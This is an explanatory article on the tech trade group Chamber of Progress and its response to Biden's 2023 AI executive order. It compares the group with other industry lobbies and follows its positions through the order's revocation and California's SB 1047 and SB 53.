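# Chamber of Progress and Biden's AI executive order: the 2023 response and the group's later positions

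## The executive order and the trade group that responded to it

US President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence", on 30 October 2023. It required developers of the largest AI models to report on their work to the federal government and directed agencies across the government to write guidance, studies and rules. Several industry groups responded, including Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group that calls itself progressive. Its chief executive, Adam Kovacevich, welcomed the order's approach and warned against overregulation. Chamber of Progress has no connection with the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a much older general business lobby that issued its own statement.

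An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. A president can issue one without a vote in Congress, and a later president can cancel it the same way, as Donald Trump did with this one on 20 January 2025, according to the US Code notes on CustomsMobile. An order cannot make new law or appropriate money. It can only direct agencies to use powers that the Constitution or an existing statute already gives them. The closing section of the official text, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), required agencies to act within existing law and available funds, and gave nobody a right to enforce the order against the government in court. The order's definition of "agency" leaves out the independent regulators, such as the Federal Trade Commission, so it could only "encourage" them to act.

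### The reporting requirement

Section 4.2 contains nearly all of the order's binding duties on companies. It directed the Secretary of Commerce, rather than the companies themselves, to start requiring reports within 90 days. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, the 1950 law on industry and national defence, for legal authority. In the Biden administration's *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order* (2023), the president compared this to mobilising the country in wartime or developing COVID vaccines.

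The duty applied to any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a potential "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a model that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers set during training), works across many contexts, and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model could meet the definition even if it had built-in safeguards.

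A company within the definition had to tell the government about:

- its current and planned training of such models, and the physical and cyber security around that training;
- who owned and held the model weights (the trained parameters themselves), and how the company protected them;
- the results of red-teaming, meaning tests that deliberately try to make a model fail or cause harm, and what the company had done to meet safety objectives.

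The red-teaming reports were to follow guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, which had 270 days to write it. In the meantime, companies had to share the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. As worded, this interim rule did not require companies to run any of these tests.

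Commerce also had to define which models and computing clusters the reporting requirement covered. Until it did, the order used the amount of computation as a stand-in for danger. The requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, which are single steps of computer arithmetic. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³.

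A standard estimate shows how high the general threshold was. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, the word fragments in the training text. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter per token to produce a prediction, and four more to work out how to correct the parameters. For a model with a trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens:

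6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 1.02 × 10²⁶

That is just above the threshold. Training a model with 70 billion parameters, enough to meet the "tens of billions" in the definition, on 2 trillion tokens would take about 8.4 × 10²³ operations, less than a hundredth of the threshold. The biological threshold was much lower, and a model with 10 billion parameters trained on about 1.7 trillion tokens would reach it.

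The order separately required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. The interim definition covered a set of machines in one data centre, with links faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training. A cluster running at that maximum would take between eleven and twelve days to reach 10²⁶ operations. Real training runs reach only part of the theoretical maximum, so a month is more realistic.

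The order doesn't say how many companies it covered, and no outside count has turned up. The number was probably very small, since a developer had to be training, or planning to train, one of the most expensive models in the field. Chamber of Progress (2024) gave some support to this when it wrote that only "a small handful" of private companies could afford the computing capacity for competitive models. Its paper backed the CREATE AI Act, a bill to provide academics and some small businesses with shared computing. The phrase is a lobby group's description of the market, not a count of firms above the 10²⁶ threshold. The number of covered companies could also grow, since computing tends to get cheaper and Commerce had the power to change the test.

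Biden described the requirement in stronger terms than the order's text supports. He said companies would have to "prove" their most powerful systems safe before release, and spoke of "rigorous independent test results". Section 4.2 requires reports, but it sets no pass mark, does not make companies hire outside testers, and gives Commerce no power to block the release of a model that tests badly.

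The order made part of an earlier voluntary arrangement mandatory. In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had made commitments to the White House on the safety and security of their systems. *After White House announcement, top tech companies form AI partnership*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, included a suggestion that an executive order could "enshrine these best practices". At the signing, Biden presented the order as building on those commitments. The reporting requirement was backed by a statute, so companies could not abandon it as they could a voluntary commitment.

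Another provision would affect companies only through future rules. It required the Commerce Department to propose regulations making US cloud providers report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. Biden based this provision on a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

### Instructions to agencies

Most of the order's 36 pages concern the government's own work. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, classes the order as applying primarily to government, not the private sector. The table gives one main instruction from each of the larger areas.

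| Area | Instruction | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Standards and red-teaming | NIST to write guidelines for safe development and for red-teaming | 270 days |
| Content labelling | Commerce to report on tools for watermarking, tracing and detecting AI-made content | 240 days |
| Civil rights | Labor Department to publish guidance for federal contractors on discrimination in AI-assisted hiring | 365 days |
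| Workers | Labor Department to publish best practices for employers who use AI | 180 days |
| Competition | Agencies to use their existing powers to promote competition in AI | None |
| Skilled immigration | State and Homeland Security departments to speed up visas for AI specialists | 90 days |
| Government use of AI | White House budget office to issue rules for agencies, including a chief AI officer in each | 150 days |

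Private firms would be free to ignore much of what the order produced. Biden said at the signing that everyone has a right to know when AI has generated or altered audio or video, but the order did not require private companies to label their output. The Labor Department's best practices were also only advice to employers.

Federal funding or regulation gave some instructions more force. Agencies that fund life-science research were to require grantees to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. Officials were also to take steps towards making AI security guidelines mandatory for critical infrastructure such as power and water systems.

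The competition provisions mattered most directly to the largest technology companies. The Federal Register text cites the risk of dominant firms using chips, computing power, cloud storage and data to disadvantage competitors, and it encourages the Federal Trade Commission to consider new rules. The order also included help for smaller players, such as a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, the shared computing facility that the CREATE AI Act would later have put into law.

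### Chamber of Progress

Kovacevich incorporated Chamber of Progress in Virginia in November 2020 and announced it in March 2021. It is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the tax category for business leagues and chambers of commerce, and is based in McLean, just outside Washington. In October 2021 it had five employees.

After Harvard, Kovacevich was spokesman for Cal Dooley, a California congressman who co-founded the moderate New Democrat Coalition. He later worked for Senator Joe Lieberman, including on Lieberman's 2004 presidential campaign. He joined Google in 2007, where he started its public policy blog and helped the company deal with antitrust scrutiny. He left in 2019 and ran North American government relations for the scooter company Lime before starting Chamber of Progress. Although he worked for Democrats, he has supported campaigns by the Republican senator Tom Cotton, a friend from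 Harvard, and he gave money to candidates of both parties while at Google.

Technology companies fund Chamber of Progress. CNBC named Amazon, Facebook and Google as funders in April 2021, and other backers on record from that year include Apple, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart, Zillow and the self-driving company Waymo. The list has since changed, and no list has turned up for October 2023, when Biden signed the order, so it is unclear which companies were funding the group then. The group does not disclose how much each company gives.

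Critics call Chamber of Progress a corporate front. Sarah Miller of the American Economic Liberties Project, an anti-monopoly group, has described it as an "astroturf group", meaning a lobby that poses as a grassroots movement. Jane Chung of the consumer group Public Citizen has said that it uses progressive slogans to advance corporate interests in Washington. Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, called it "the tech companies' Chamber of Commerce". In April 2021 Politico published a leaked email in which a Google employee asked colleagues to help the group fill a job and mentioned that Google was in "regular communication" with it.

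The group answers the charge of astroturfing partly through how it describes itself. Its National Law Review profile, *Chamber of Progress*, opens by denying that it is "just another business group". The profile calls it a "center-left tech industry policy coalition" and says its corporate partners have neither a vote nor a veto on its positions. Because that description names the tech industry, "astroturf" in the strict sense does not fit very well. The more serious charge is that the progressive label gives cover to positions the funders would want anyway. The rule about votes and vetoes doesn't answer that charge, because a funder can always stop paying.

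Chamber of Progress has a mixed record of siding with its funders. In 2021 it supported higher corporate taxes to help pay for Biden's infrastructure plan, even though the increase would have cost its funders money. It also backed two voting-rights bills, at no cost to them. But on questions close to its funders' business, it has tended to take their side. It led opposition to a package of antitrust bills in 2021, and it opposed California proposals to reclassify some ride-hailing and delivery drivers as employees.

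### Its positions on AI before the order

Chamber of Progress had taken a position on AI regulation months before Biden signed the executive order. In May 2023, a Senate subcommittee questioned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and some senators suggested that AI tools should need a licence. In Chamber of Progress' *Senate hearing with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman focuses on generative chatbots*, Kovacevich complained that lawmakers had an early sense of the risks but "less vision for the positive difference AI can make". The group did not reject all regulation, and had written to the subcommittee that week about the benefits of AI and where regulators could add consumer protections as the technology developed.

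Chamber of Progress (2023) stated its view most fully in a letter to the leaders of both parties in Congress on 16 June, sent jointly with the startup advocacy group Engine and the Small Business & Entrepreneurship Council. The three groups wrote that Congress had held eight hearings on AI in three months but had not heard from a single small AI business all year. They objected in particular to proposals for a federal agency to license AI software and for a "pause" on AI development. They argued that licensing would create hurdles that the biggest firms could clear easily but that would be "ruinous for small businesses and startups", and that a pause would protect companies that already had products from those still trying to catch up.

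The objection has merit because the cost of getting a licence does not shrink in proportion to the size of the firm, so a rule written for large firms can end up protecting them. It also suits a group partly funded by large firms, since a licensing agency would have constrained them too. The letter therefore does little to show whether the group's account of itself or its critics' account is right. The objection is also much weaker against a rule with a size threshold, which the order had. The order created neither a licence nor a pause, and a startup would have had to train on an extraordinary scale to come under the general reporting requirement, although the lower biological threshold could have covered a smaller laboratory.

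By September, Chamber of Progress had taken a warmer tone towards Congress. Senator Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, was about to hold the first of his AI Insight Forums, closed meetings between senators and outside experts. His guest list included the startup Hugging Face as well as Meta, IBM and Microsoft. In a letter to Schumer, Bagchi (2023), the group's vice president for technology policy, praised the mix and hoped the forum would lead to legislation that "safeguards the public interest" and keeps the AI business competitive. The group was therefore publicly open to some kind of AI law, though Bagchi did not describe what should be in it.

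On 30 October 2023, the same day as the order, Chamber of Progress published part of its comments to the US Copyright Office in *AI Copyright Comment Period Closes at USCO* (2023). The group argued that new legislation on generative AI and copyright was "not needed", that intermediate copying (such as copying works to assemble training data) has always been fair use, and that no law should give artists ownership of a style. The order Biden signed that afternoon did not settle these questions. It directed the Patent and Trademark Office to recommend possible executive action on copyright, but only after the Copyright Office had finished its own study.

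## What Chamber of Progress and other industry groups said in October 2023

Kovacevich welcomed the order's approach and warned against overregulation, but the text of his statement has not turned up on the group's website or in press coverage. Neither Axios nor FedScoop's *Tech groups push back on Biden AI executive order* quoted Chamber of Progress when reporting on the industry's reaction. Without his wording, it is unclear how warmly he welcomed the approach, what he counted as overregulation, whether he named any provision, or what he wanted Congress and the agencies to do next.

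Chamber of Progress's earlier positions partly explain its response to the order, but they don't establish what Kovacevich was warning against. In June, the group had objected to a federal licensing agency and to a pause on AI development, and the order included neither. Kovacevich may have been warning against those ideas, against the rules that agencies would now write, or against something in the order itself. The group had also asked for some of what Biden wanted. In a May letter to the Senate subcommittee, it urged Congress to pass comprehensive privacy legislation as a guardrail for AI and to make sure that discriminatory AI models did not harm people or leave them behind. Biden pressed Congress for privacy legislation at the signing, and the order contained measures against discrimination, so it is unsurprising that the group welcomed it.

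The group mentioned the order again in a later press release, *CHIPS Act and broadband initiative helped consumers, supported American leadership on tech*. The release summarised Biden's technology record favourably and included his "sweeping executive order" on AI alongside the voluntary commitments from industry. It is consistent with a friendly view of the order, but it is brief, and "sweeping" is weak praise at most. NetChoice used the same word in *Biden Releases AI Red Tape Wishlist in New Executive Order*, the most hostile of the industry statements.

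### The other groups' verdicts

Other industry groups issued fuller statements around the time of the signing. They included NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies that campaigns against regulation; the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), which represents software and information businesses; TechNet, a network of technology executives; and Business Roundtable (2023), which represents the chief executives of large American companies in many industries. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce published its response as *AI EO Timeline* (2023). No statement on the order from the Consumer Technology Association, the trade body for consumer electronics, has turned up.

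| Group | Overall verdict | Provisions praised | Provisions opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chamber of Progress | Welcomed the approach | Unknown | Warned against overregulation; details unknown |
| NetChoice | The wrong approach | None | The order as a whole; named no provision |
| U.S. Chamber | A step forward, with more work needed | Skilled immigration, coordination within government, faster standards | Short, overlapping deadlines; feared overreach by regulators |
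| SIIA | Pleased with much of it | Privacy, education, content provenance, cybersecurity, shared research computing | Some requirements on companies, Homeland Security's role in schools, the competition provision |
| TechNet | Will strengthen US leadership in AI | Training, skilled immigration, shared research computing, cyber defence, health and education | None |
| Business Roundtable | Appreciated the focus on AI | None named | None |

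Much of the praise went to provisions that would help companies or cost them little, such as easier visas and publicly funded computing. The reporting requirement, which placed the most direct duty on AI developers, got much less attention. SIIA discussed the government's review of foundation models, but TechNet, Business Roundtable and the U.S. Chamber did not mention the requirement, so their approval of the order is weak evidence of whether they supported it.

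The groups also had very little time to read the order, which FedScoop put at 111 pages and nearly 20,000 words. TechNet's president, Linda Moore, endorsed it in a statement issued before Biden signed it. According to TechNet's round-up of the week, she then attended the ceremony and told the *New York Times* that the administration was "providing a really good foundation". TechNet had released its own federal AI framework a week earlier, and Moore's statement described the order's workforce measures as policies the group had long supported.

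Business Roundtable was much more guarded. Its chief executive, Joshua Bolten, said he appreciated the administration's "focus on this important issue" and encouraged policymakers to work closely with business. Neither remark indicates whether the group supported the order.

### What the critics objected to

NetChoice rejected the order outright. Carl Szabo, its vice president and general counsel, called it a "back-door regulatory scheme for the wider economy". He argued that many regulations already governed AI, and that Biden should have examined how to apply them to new problems before adding more. He said the order would keep new companies out of the market and that any AI investment would risk being shut down "at the whims of government bureaucrats".

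That last claim goes well beyond the order's text. Under the order, the Commerce Department could not block a model's release or shut down an investment. Agencies might have written tougher rules later, but only under existing law. Szabo's point about existing regulation is also weaker than it sounds, because much of the order told agencies to use the powers they already had, which is roughly what he recommended.

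Szabo's complaint about presidential power had a stronger basis. Biden had used the Defense Production Act to demand reports about commercial software, and opponents of the order objected to this in 2024. But Szabo did not mention the act or any specific provision of the order.

Szabo's concern for new companies resembles Chamber of Progress's June argument against licensing. But the order created no licence, and its reporting requirement applied to almost no startups, so the two groups could both worry about small firms and still judge the order differently.

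The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's objections were narrower. Tom Quaadman, who ran its Technology Engagement Center, began by citing competition from China and argued for a risk-based framework backed by industry standards. He called the order a step towards that goal. He mainly objected that its short, overlapping deadlines would leave too little time for outside comment, lead to badly informed rules and make it harder for agencies to work together.

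The deadlines were tight. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *President Biden Issues Long-Awaited Artificial Intelligence (AI) Executive Order*, the order gave more than twenty agencies instructions to carry out within 30 to 365 days. The Commerce Department had 90 days to start requiring reports from developers. A public comment period commonly lasts 30 to 60 days, so holding one would have taken between a third and two-thirds of that time, not counting the time needed to read the comments.

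Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, told Axios that methods for red-teaming and for detecting AI-made content did not yet exist in many of the areas where the administration wanted standards. NIST nonetheless had 270 days to write its red-teaming guidelines. Tom Romanoff of the Bipartisan Policy Center, another think tank, told FedScoop that agencies had a history of missing deadlines on technology rules and that he could see it happening again. Missed deadlines would leave companies facing a long period of uncertainty rather than a rush of hasty rules.

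The U.S. Chamber also praised the order for speeding up the development of standards. Technical standards are usually voluntary, and companies often help write them, so a business lobby has good reason to want them soon even while it wants binding rules to be developed slowly.

Quaadman also warned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau not to treat the order as a licence to do as they pleased, and said they had to respect the major questions doctrine. Under this doctrine, the Supreme Court requires an agency to show clear authority from Congress before it decides matters of vast economic and political importance. The order gave him little to object to here, because there were limits on what it could tell agencies to do. His warning makes more sense as a message to the regulators, who might have taken the president's encouragement as political cover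 for ambitious new rules.

### SIIA's mixed response

SIIA discussed the order in more detail than the other groups did. Paul Lekas, its senior vice president for global public policy, said the order could be a model for other democracies and a guide for Congress. He welcomed that it built on the voluntary commitments, which fifteen companies had made by then. He also supported Biden's call for a federal privacy law, as Chamber of Progress had done in May.

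Lekas then set out three concerns. He was pleased that the review of foundation models concentrated on serious risks to security, the economy and public health, but he thought the order placed requirements on companies that were "not well calibrated to those risks". This criticism has some merit, because under the interim rule a developer above the computing threshold had to report even if its model was bad at every dangerous task in the order's definition. But Lekas did not say which requirements he meant or how he would change them, and reporting is a fairly light duty compared with a licence or a mandatory outside test.

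Lekas's second concern was that the Department of Homeland Security would lead the evaluation of AI in classrooms, because the government counts schools as part of the country's critical infrastructure. He asked that the Department of Education at least take part. The order separately directed that department to write resources and guidance on AI in education within a year. This did not resolve his concern, because the order did not put the department in charge of the infrastructure review.

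The third was competition. Lekas argued that the "directive to the FTC" to focus on AI markets would undermine American technological leadership. "Directive" is too strong, because the order only encouraged the FTC to do this. His group's members, which included Adobe, Apple and Google according to FedScoop, also had an obvious interest in the matter. Google was on trial in a federal antitrust case that autumn.

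The Silicon Valley Leadership Group also found it encouraging that the White House recognised the importance of competition. Chamber of Progress had led opposition to antitrust bills in 2021. In a September 2023 letter, Bagchi praised "robust competition across the entire spectrum of AI enterprises" and credited major American firms with a "pivotal role" in spreading AI. No comment from Chamber of Progress on the order's competition provision has turned up, and its earlier positions could be consistent with either supporting or opposing it.

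Journalists presented SIIA's mixed response in different ways. FedScoop grouped SIIA with NetChoice and the U.S. Chamber in an article about groups that were pushing back against the order. It later added more of SIIA's comments, including its "top-level support" for the order. Axios reported that technology groups had "lined up to praise" the order and presented NetChoice as the other side. Both accounts are defensible, since SIIA and the U.S. Chamber approved of the order overall but criticised parts of it. Dividing the groups into supporters and opponents hides this mix, and Kovacevich's response, which combined a welcome with a warning, would have been just as hard to classify.

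The Washington Times (2023) reported that "Big Tech and free-market advocates" were criticizing the order. NetChoice represents some of the biggest technology companies, but Microsoft, which is as big as any of them, publicly praised the order the same day.

### What the companies said for themselves

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called the order "another critical step forward in the governance of AI technology". Kent Walker, president of global affairs at Google's parent company, Alphabet, was more cautious. He said the company was reviewing the order and was confident that its existing practices would align with the order's principles.

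IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told BigDATAwire (2023) that the order sent a message that AI used by the US government would be responsible AI. His praise was for the rules on government use, so it did not commit IBM to a position on what developers should have to report.

Several of the warmest responses came from companies that stood to gain from the order. Digimarc, which sells digital watermarking, welcomed the order's attention to watermarking. Adobe had championed content authentication, and a group of AI security companies supported the order's work on security threats. Aaron Levie of the cloud storage company Box gave the strongest praise, calling the order the "gold standard" for how governments should regulate AI at that point. Box did not train models on the scale the reporting requirement covered. The praise may be sincere, but it warrants the same caution about self-interest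 as the trade groups' objections.

Trade group membership is a poor guide to what a company thinks. Axios noted that Meta, Google and Amazon belonged to NetChoice and also to industry groups that had welcomed the order. FedScoop listed Google as a member of both NetChoice, which considered the order entirely the wrong approach, and SIIA, which thought much of it was good. Both groups responded on the same day, and Walker, who spoke for Google, took neither position.

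One innocent explanation is that a company may join a trade group for its work on one issue and ignore what it says about others. NetChoice, for example, was best known at the time for suing states over their social media laws, which mattered a lot to Meta and Google. A group's staff may also write a same-day statement without asking every member.

A more cynical explanation is that large companies want to appear cooperative in their own statements while a trade group attacks the policy for them. This also gives them allies on both sides, whatever happens next. The overlapping memberships fit both explanations equally well. Choosing between them would require evidence of what the companies told the groups in private, and none has emerged for this order.

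Amazon, Facebook and Google were among Chamber of Progress's funders in 2021, but Kovacevich's welcome of the order is likewise not evidence that those companies supported it. According to its National Law Review profile, the group does not speak for individual partner companies and keeps to its principles even when they disagree. Critics who see the group as a corporate front have reason to doubt that it holds to its principles in such cases. They would still have trouble saying which corporate view Kovacevich was passing on, since the companies were funding more than one.

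Axios expected the companies' positions to become clearer as the government carried out the order. That was reasonable, because a company commenting on a specific rule has to say what it wants changed.

### The White House's list of supporters

On 31 October, the White House (2023) published a long round-up of praise from members of Congress, companies, unions and advocacy groups. One of the nine entries under "Industry Leaders" was a single sentence from Quaadman's statement, saying that the U.S. Chamber appreciated the order's priorities on skilled workers, coordination and standards. The White House left out the next sentence, which began with "However", and everything after it, including his complaint about deadlines and his warning to regulators. It also left out his earlier remark that more work needed to be done.

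The quotation was accurate, but anyone who read only the round-up would have thought the U.S. Chamber supported the order without reservation. The White House did include some reservations from other people. Representative Suzan DelBene said that executive action "can only take us so far", and Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, said there was still much to do. Both wanted the government to do more, whereas Quaadman wanted it to slow down and stay within limits.

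Protect AI, which makes security tools for AI systems, signed a joint statement in the round-up that called the order a welcome and necessary step. Its chief executive, Ian Swanson, told FedScoop that the order was a good first step but that the White House needed to hear from more people than "the big three or big five technology companies". Chamber of Progress had made a similar complaint in June about Congress and small AI businesses.

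The White House round-up did not quote Chamber of Progress. It also omitted TechNet, which had only praised the order and whose president attended the signing, so the omission is no sign that Kovacevich was too critical. The bar for inclusion was not high either. One entry was a post from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, that called the order a milestone and pointed readers to the White House's own fact sheet. Quaadman's entry could mislead a reader looking for Kovacevich's group, because it opens with "The Chamber appreciates" but refers to the U.S. Chamber.

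## The group's position from implementation to revocation and after, 2024 to 2026

Biden's order told agencies to draft rules and collect comments, so lobby groups soon had specific proposals to answer. In November 2023 the White House budget office (OMB) published draft rules on how agencies should use AI. In February 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, asked what the government should do about open models, whose developers let anyone download the weights. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed turning the order's reporting requirement into a standing rule that would require quarterly reports.

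No comment by Chamber of Progress on any of these proposals has turned up. It may have filed one that was missed, because consultations like these can draw hundreds of submissions that are hard to search.

Other groups did take part. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) told OMB that AI could make the federal government more efficient and easier for the public to deal with. The Center for Data Innovation (2024) urged the NTIA not to restrict open models. It compared the question to earlier fights over encryption and argued that restrictions would do little about the risks while slowing innovation and reducing competition. The NTIA's July report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), was fairly close to that view. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and hold off on restrictions for now.

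### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

Opponents of the order meanwhile challenged its legal basis. On 21 March 2024 a House subcommittee held a hearing called "White House Overreach on AI". According to the U.S. House of Representatives transcript, its Republican chair, Nancy Mace, called the order "monumentally lengthy" and said it corralled dozens of agencies "into a massive posse". Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, testified that the order imposed burdens without authority from Congress (Chilson, 2024, *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*). He now ran AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies.

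The Defense Production Act lets the government collect information about the industries that national defence depends on, and the Commerce Department had long used it to survey defence suppliers. A defender of the order could argue that the reporting requirement was another such survey. Critics answered that Congress wrote the act to secure supplies, and that a permanent duty to report on commercial software amounted to regulation. The government probably had a better case for demanding information than it would have had for requiring a licence, which the act does not mention. Its case weakened as a single survey turned into quarterly reports with no end date. No court settled the question before Trump revoked the order.

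The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal the order. That month, more than 45 organisations sent Congress a letter organised by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, and the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association. According to Gastfriend (2024), they wanted Congress to authorise the US AI Safety Institute, a Biden administration body within NIST that worked on testing AI models. Authorisation would have established the institute in statute, so a later president could not have abolished it simply by signing an order.

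Chamber of Progress has made no known statement on the Defense Production Act. When it argued against licensing in 2023, it cited the cost to small firms and did not raise the limits of presidential power.

### California's frontier-model bill

The group's most detailed comments on rules for large AI models in 2024 were about a California bill, SB 1047. The bill used the same general threshold as the order, 10²⁶ operations, and later versions added a training cost of more than $100 million. It demanded much more than the order did. Developers would have had to write and follow safety plans, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. California's attorney general could have sued them.

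In April 2024, Todd O'Boyle, Chamber of Progress's senior director of technology policy, set out the group's opposition to California's SB 1047 in *CA SB 1047 AI Safety Bill OPPOSE*. He argued that the bill threatened advances in education, medicine and the creative industries. He praised one part, a public computing cluster called CalCompute, but thought the rest outweighed it. His support for CalCompute was consistent with the group's support for shared federal computing in the CREATE AI Act.

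On its campaign page, *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, Chamber of Progress said the bill discriminated against startups. Few startups could have trained a model large enough to fall under the bill, but the group argued that frontier models are "the foundational tools that startups and new players in AI use" to build their products. This is a better argument than the group's 2023 warning about licensing, because exempting startups through a size threshold doesn't answer it. They could still suffer if the bill made the models they rely on worse or more expensive.

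How much startups would suffer depends on how they get the model. Suppose a developer spends $100 million on training and $5 million on tests and audits. Its costs rise by 5 per cent, which would hardly ruin the startups that pay to use the model. The risk is greater for startups that rely on open models, because a developer that publishes its weights cannot stop strangers from modifying them, and it might stop publishing them if it faced lawsuits over the results. The group's argument is therefore much stronger as a defence of open models than of startups in general.

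In August, Chamber of Progress and seven other organisations asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill. One of them was NetChoice, which had reacted very differently from Chamber of Progress to Biden's order. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) objected that some of the bill's mandates went beyond the EU's AI Act and that lawmakers had reduced CalCompute to a feasibility study.

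The letter also called the harms the bill was meant to prevent "theoretical", giving mass-casualty chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as its example, but called the damage to California's economy "all too real". California had not enacted the bill, so the economic damage was also a prediction.

The passage is hard to square with the group's response to Biden's order, since the order had referred to the same kinds of weapons in defining the models it covered. Chamber of Progress was one of eight signatories to the letter and may not have chosen every word, but it quoted the passage in its own press release, *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024), so it was evidently comfortable with it.

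Chamber of Progress's opposition to SB 1047 was consistent with its 2023 position, since the bill came much closer than the executive order had to the kind of regulation the group opposed that year. Someone can accept that companies should report on a remote danger and still think it a poor reason to expose them to lawsuits. But the group now treated the risks more lightly than it had in 2023. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

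### What the revocation ended

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office, as one of 78 executive orders and memoranda he rescinded together. On 23 January he signed a new order, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", directing agencies to review what they had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy. The new order also called for an AI action plan within six months (DLA Piper, *White House AI Executive Order sets its sights on free-market innovation*, 2025).

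The second order was needed because revoking an instruction doesn't undo what agencies have already done. Published reports remain public, and memoranda stay in force until someone replaces them.

| Work under Biden's order | Position after the revocation |
|---|---|
| Reports from developers of the largest models and owners of large clusters | Commerce no longer had an instruction to require them; its quarterly reporting rule was still only a proposal |
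| Published reports and guidance | Remained unless an agency withdrew or replaced them |
| OMB rules on government use of AI | Remained until OMB revised them, which Trump told it to do within 60 days |
| AI Safety Institute | Stayed open at first; Commerce renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 |
| Tasks that agencies had not finished | Agencies no longer had to finish them |

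The main loss was the reporting requirement. Bloomberg Government's *Biden’s Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025) said the revocation immediately halted the key safety and transparency requirements for developers. The Defense Production Act was still law, so a later administration could try to use it to require reporting again.

Much of the rest was already complete. Shaundra Watson of the Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group for software companies, told the IAPP that finished reports and recommendations would probably stay in place unless agencies worked to replace them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) noted that Trump had also left in place a Biden order from the previous week on building AI data centres. OMB replaced its rules on government use of AI that April but kept the requirement for each agency to have a chief AI officer.

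### Reactions to the revocation

No statement about the revocation by Chamber of Progress or Kovacevich has turned up, from before or after 20 January, so it is unknown whether the group regretted the decision.

According to Quartz, NetChoice called the rollback of Biden's AI "red tape" critical to American leadership in technology, a position consistent with its 2023 response. The Washington Times (2025) reported praise from others in industry and from Trump's supporters. Bob Gourley, a former chief technology officer of the Defense Intelligence Agency, said that most of AI's problems required faster innovation. Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group, focused on Biden's use of emergency powers.

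Other companies and trade groups were already proposing what should follow the order. Alexandr Wang, chief executive of the data company Scale AI, wrote to Trump and congressional leaders the next day. Axios (2025) reported that he wanted frontier models tested and agencies to work out where existing rules applied and where new ones were needed. Aaron Cooper of the BSA asked for a national research strategy and a better-trained AI workforce. Biden's order had at least begun work on what both men wanted, which suggests that not everyone in the industry had wanted to start over.

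One criticism of the revocation was that it favoured business. In *Trump Revokes Biden’s EO on AI, Increasing Risk to Americans*, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called it a "giant handout" and said that the people around Trump wanted to end regulation "not to speed innovation but to boost profits". This overstates the direct effects, because the reporting requirement covered few companies and cost little to meet. His criticism is more plausible if he meant that companies could now expect fewer rules.

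The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, called the repeal dangerous in a statement. Alondra Nelson, a fellow there who had helped write Biden's order, told Axios that repeal without a "thoughtful replacement" was self-defeating. Three days later Trump ordered an action plan that could count as a replacement, but it put no duty on developers.

Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the Center for Democracy and Technology, told MeriTalk that the agencies' work had been "largely in line with the priorities President Trump laid out" in his first term. OMB's decision to keep the chief AI officers is some evidence for her view.

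### California again, and a request to Trump

Chamber of Progress next faced California's SB 53, which was much closer to Biden's reporting requirement. The law, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. It does not include a shutdown requirement or make companies hire outside auditors. According to a California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers had cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed risk assessments for internally used models from the public disclosure rules. Developers would instead send summaries of those assessments to the state's emergency services office in confidence.

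Chamber of Progress still opposed the bill, as did the Silicon Valley Leadership Group. TechNet, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the California Chamber of Commerce said they would oppose it unless lawmakers amended it. Anthropic, one of the companies the bill would regulate, supported it.

The group's objection to SB 53 is harder to reconcile with its welcome for Biden's order than its opposition to SB 1047 was. It may have objected mainly to a state making the rules, or to parts of SB 53 that the order lacked, such as publication requirements and whistleblower protections. It may also have become more hostile to reporting rules. The earlier argument about small firms does little to explain the objection, since SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

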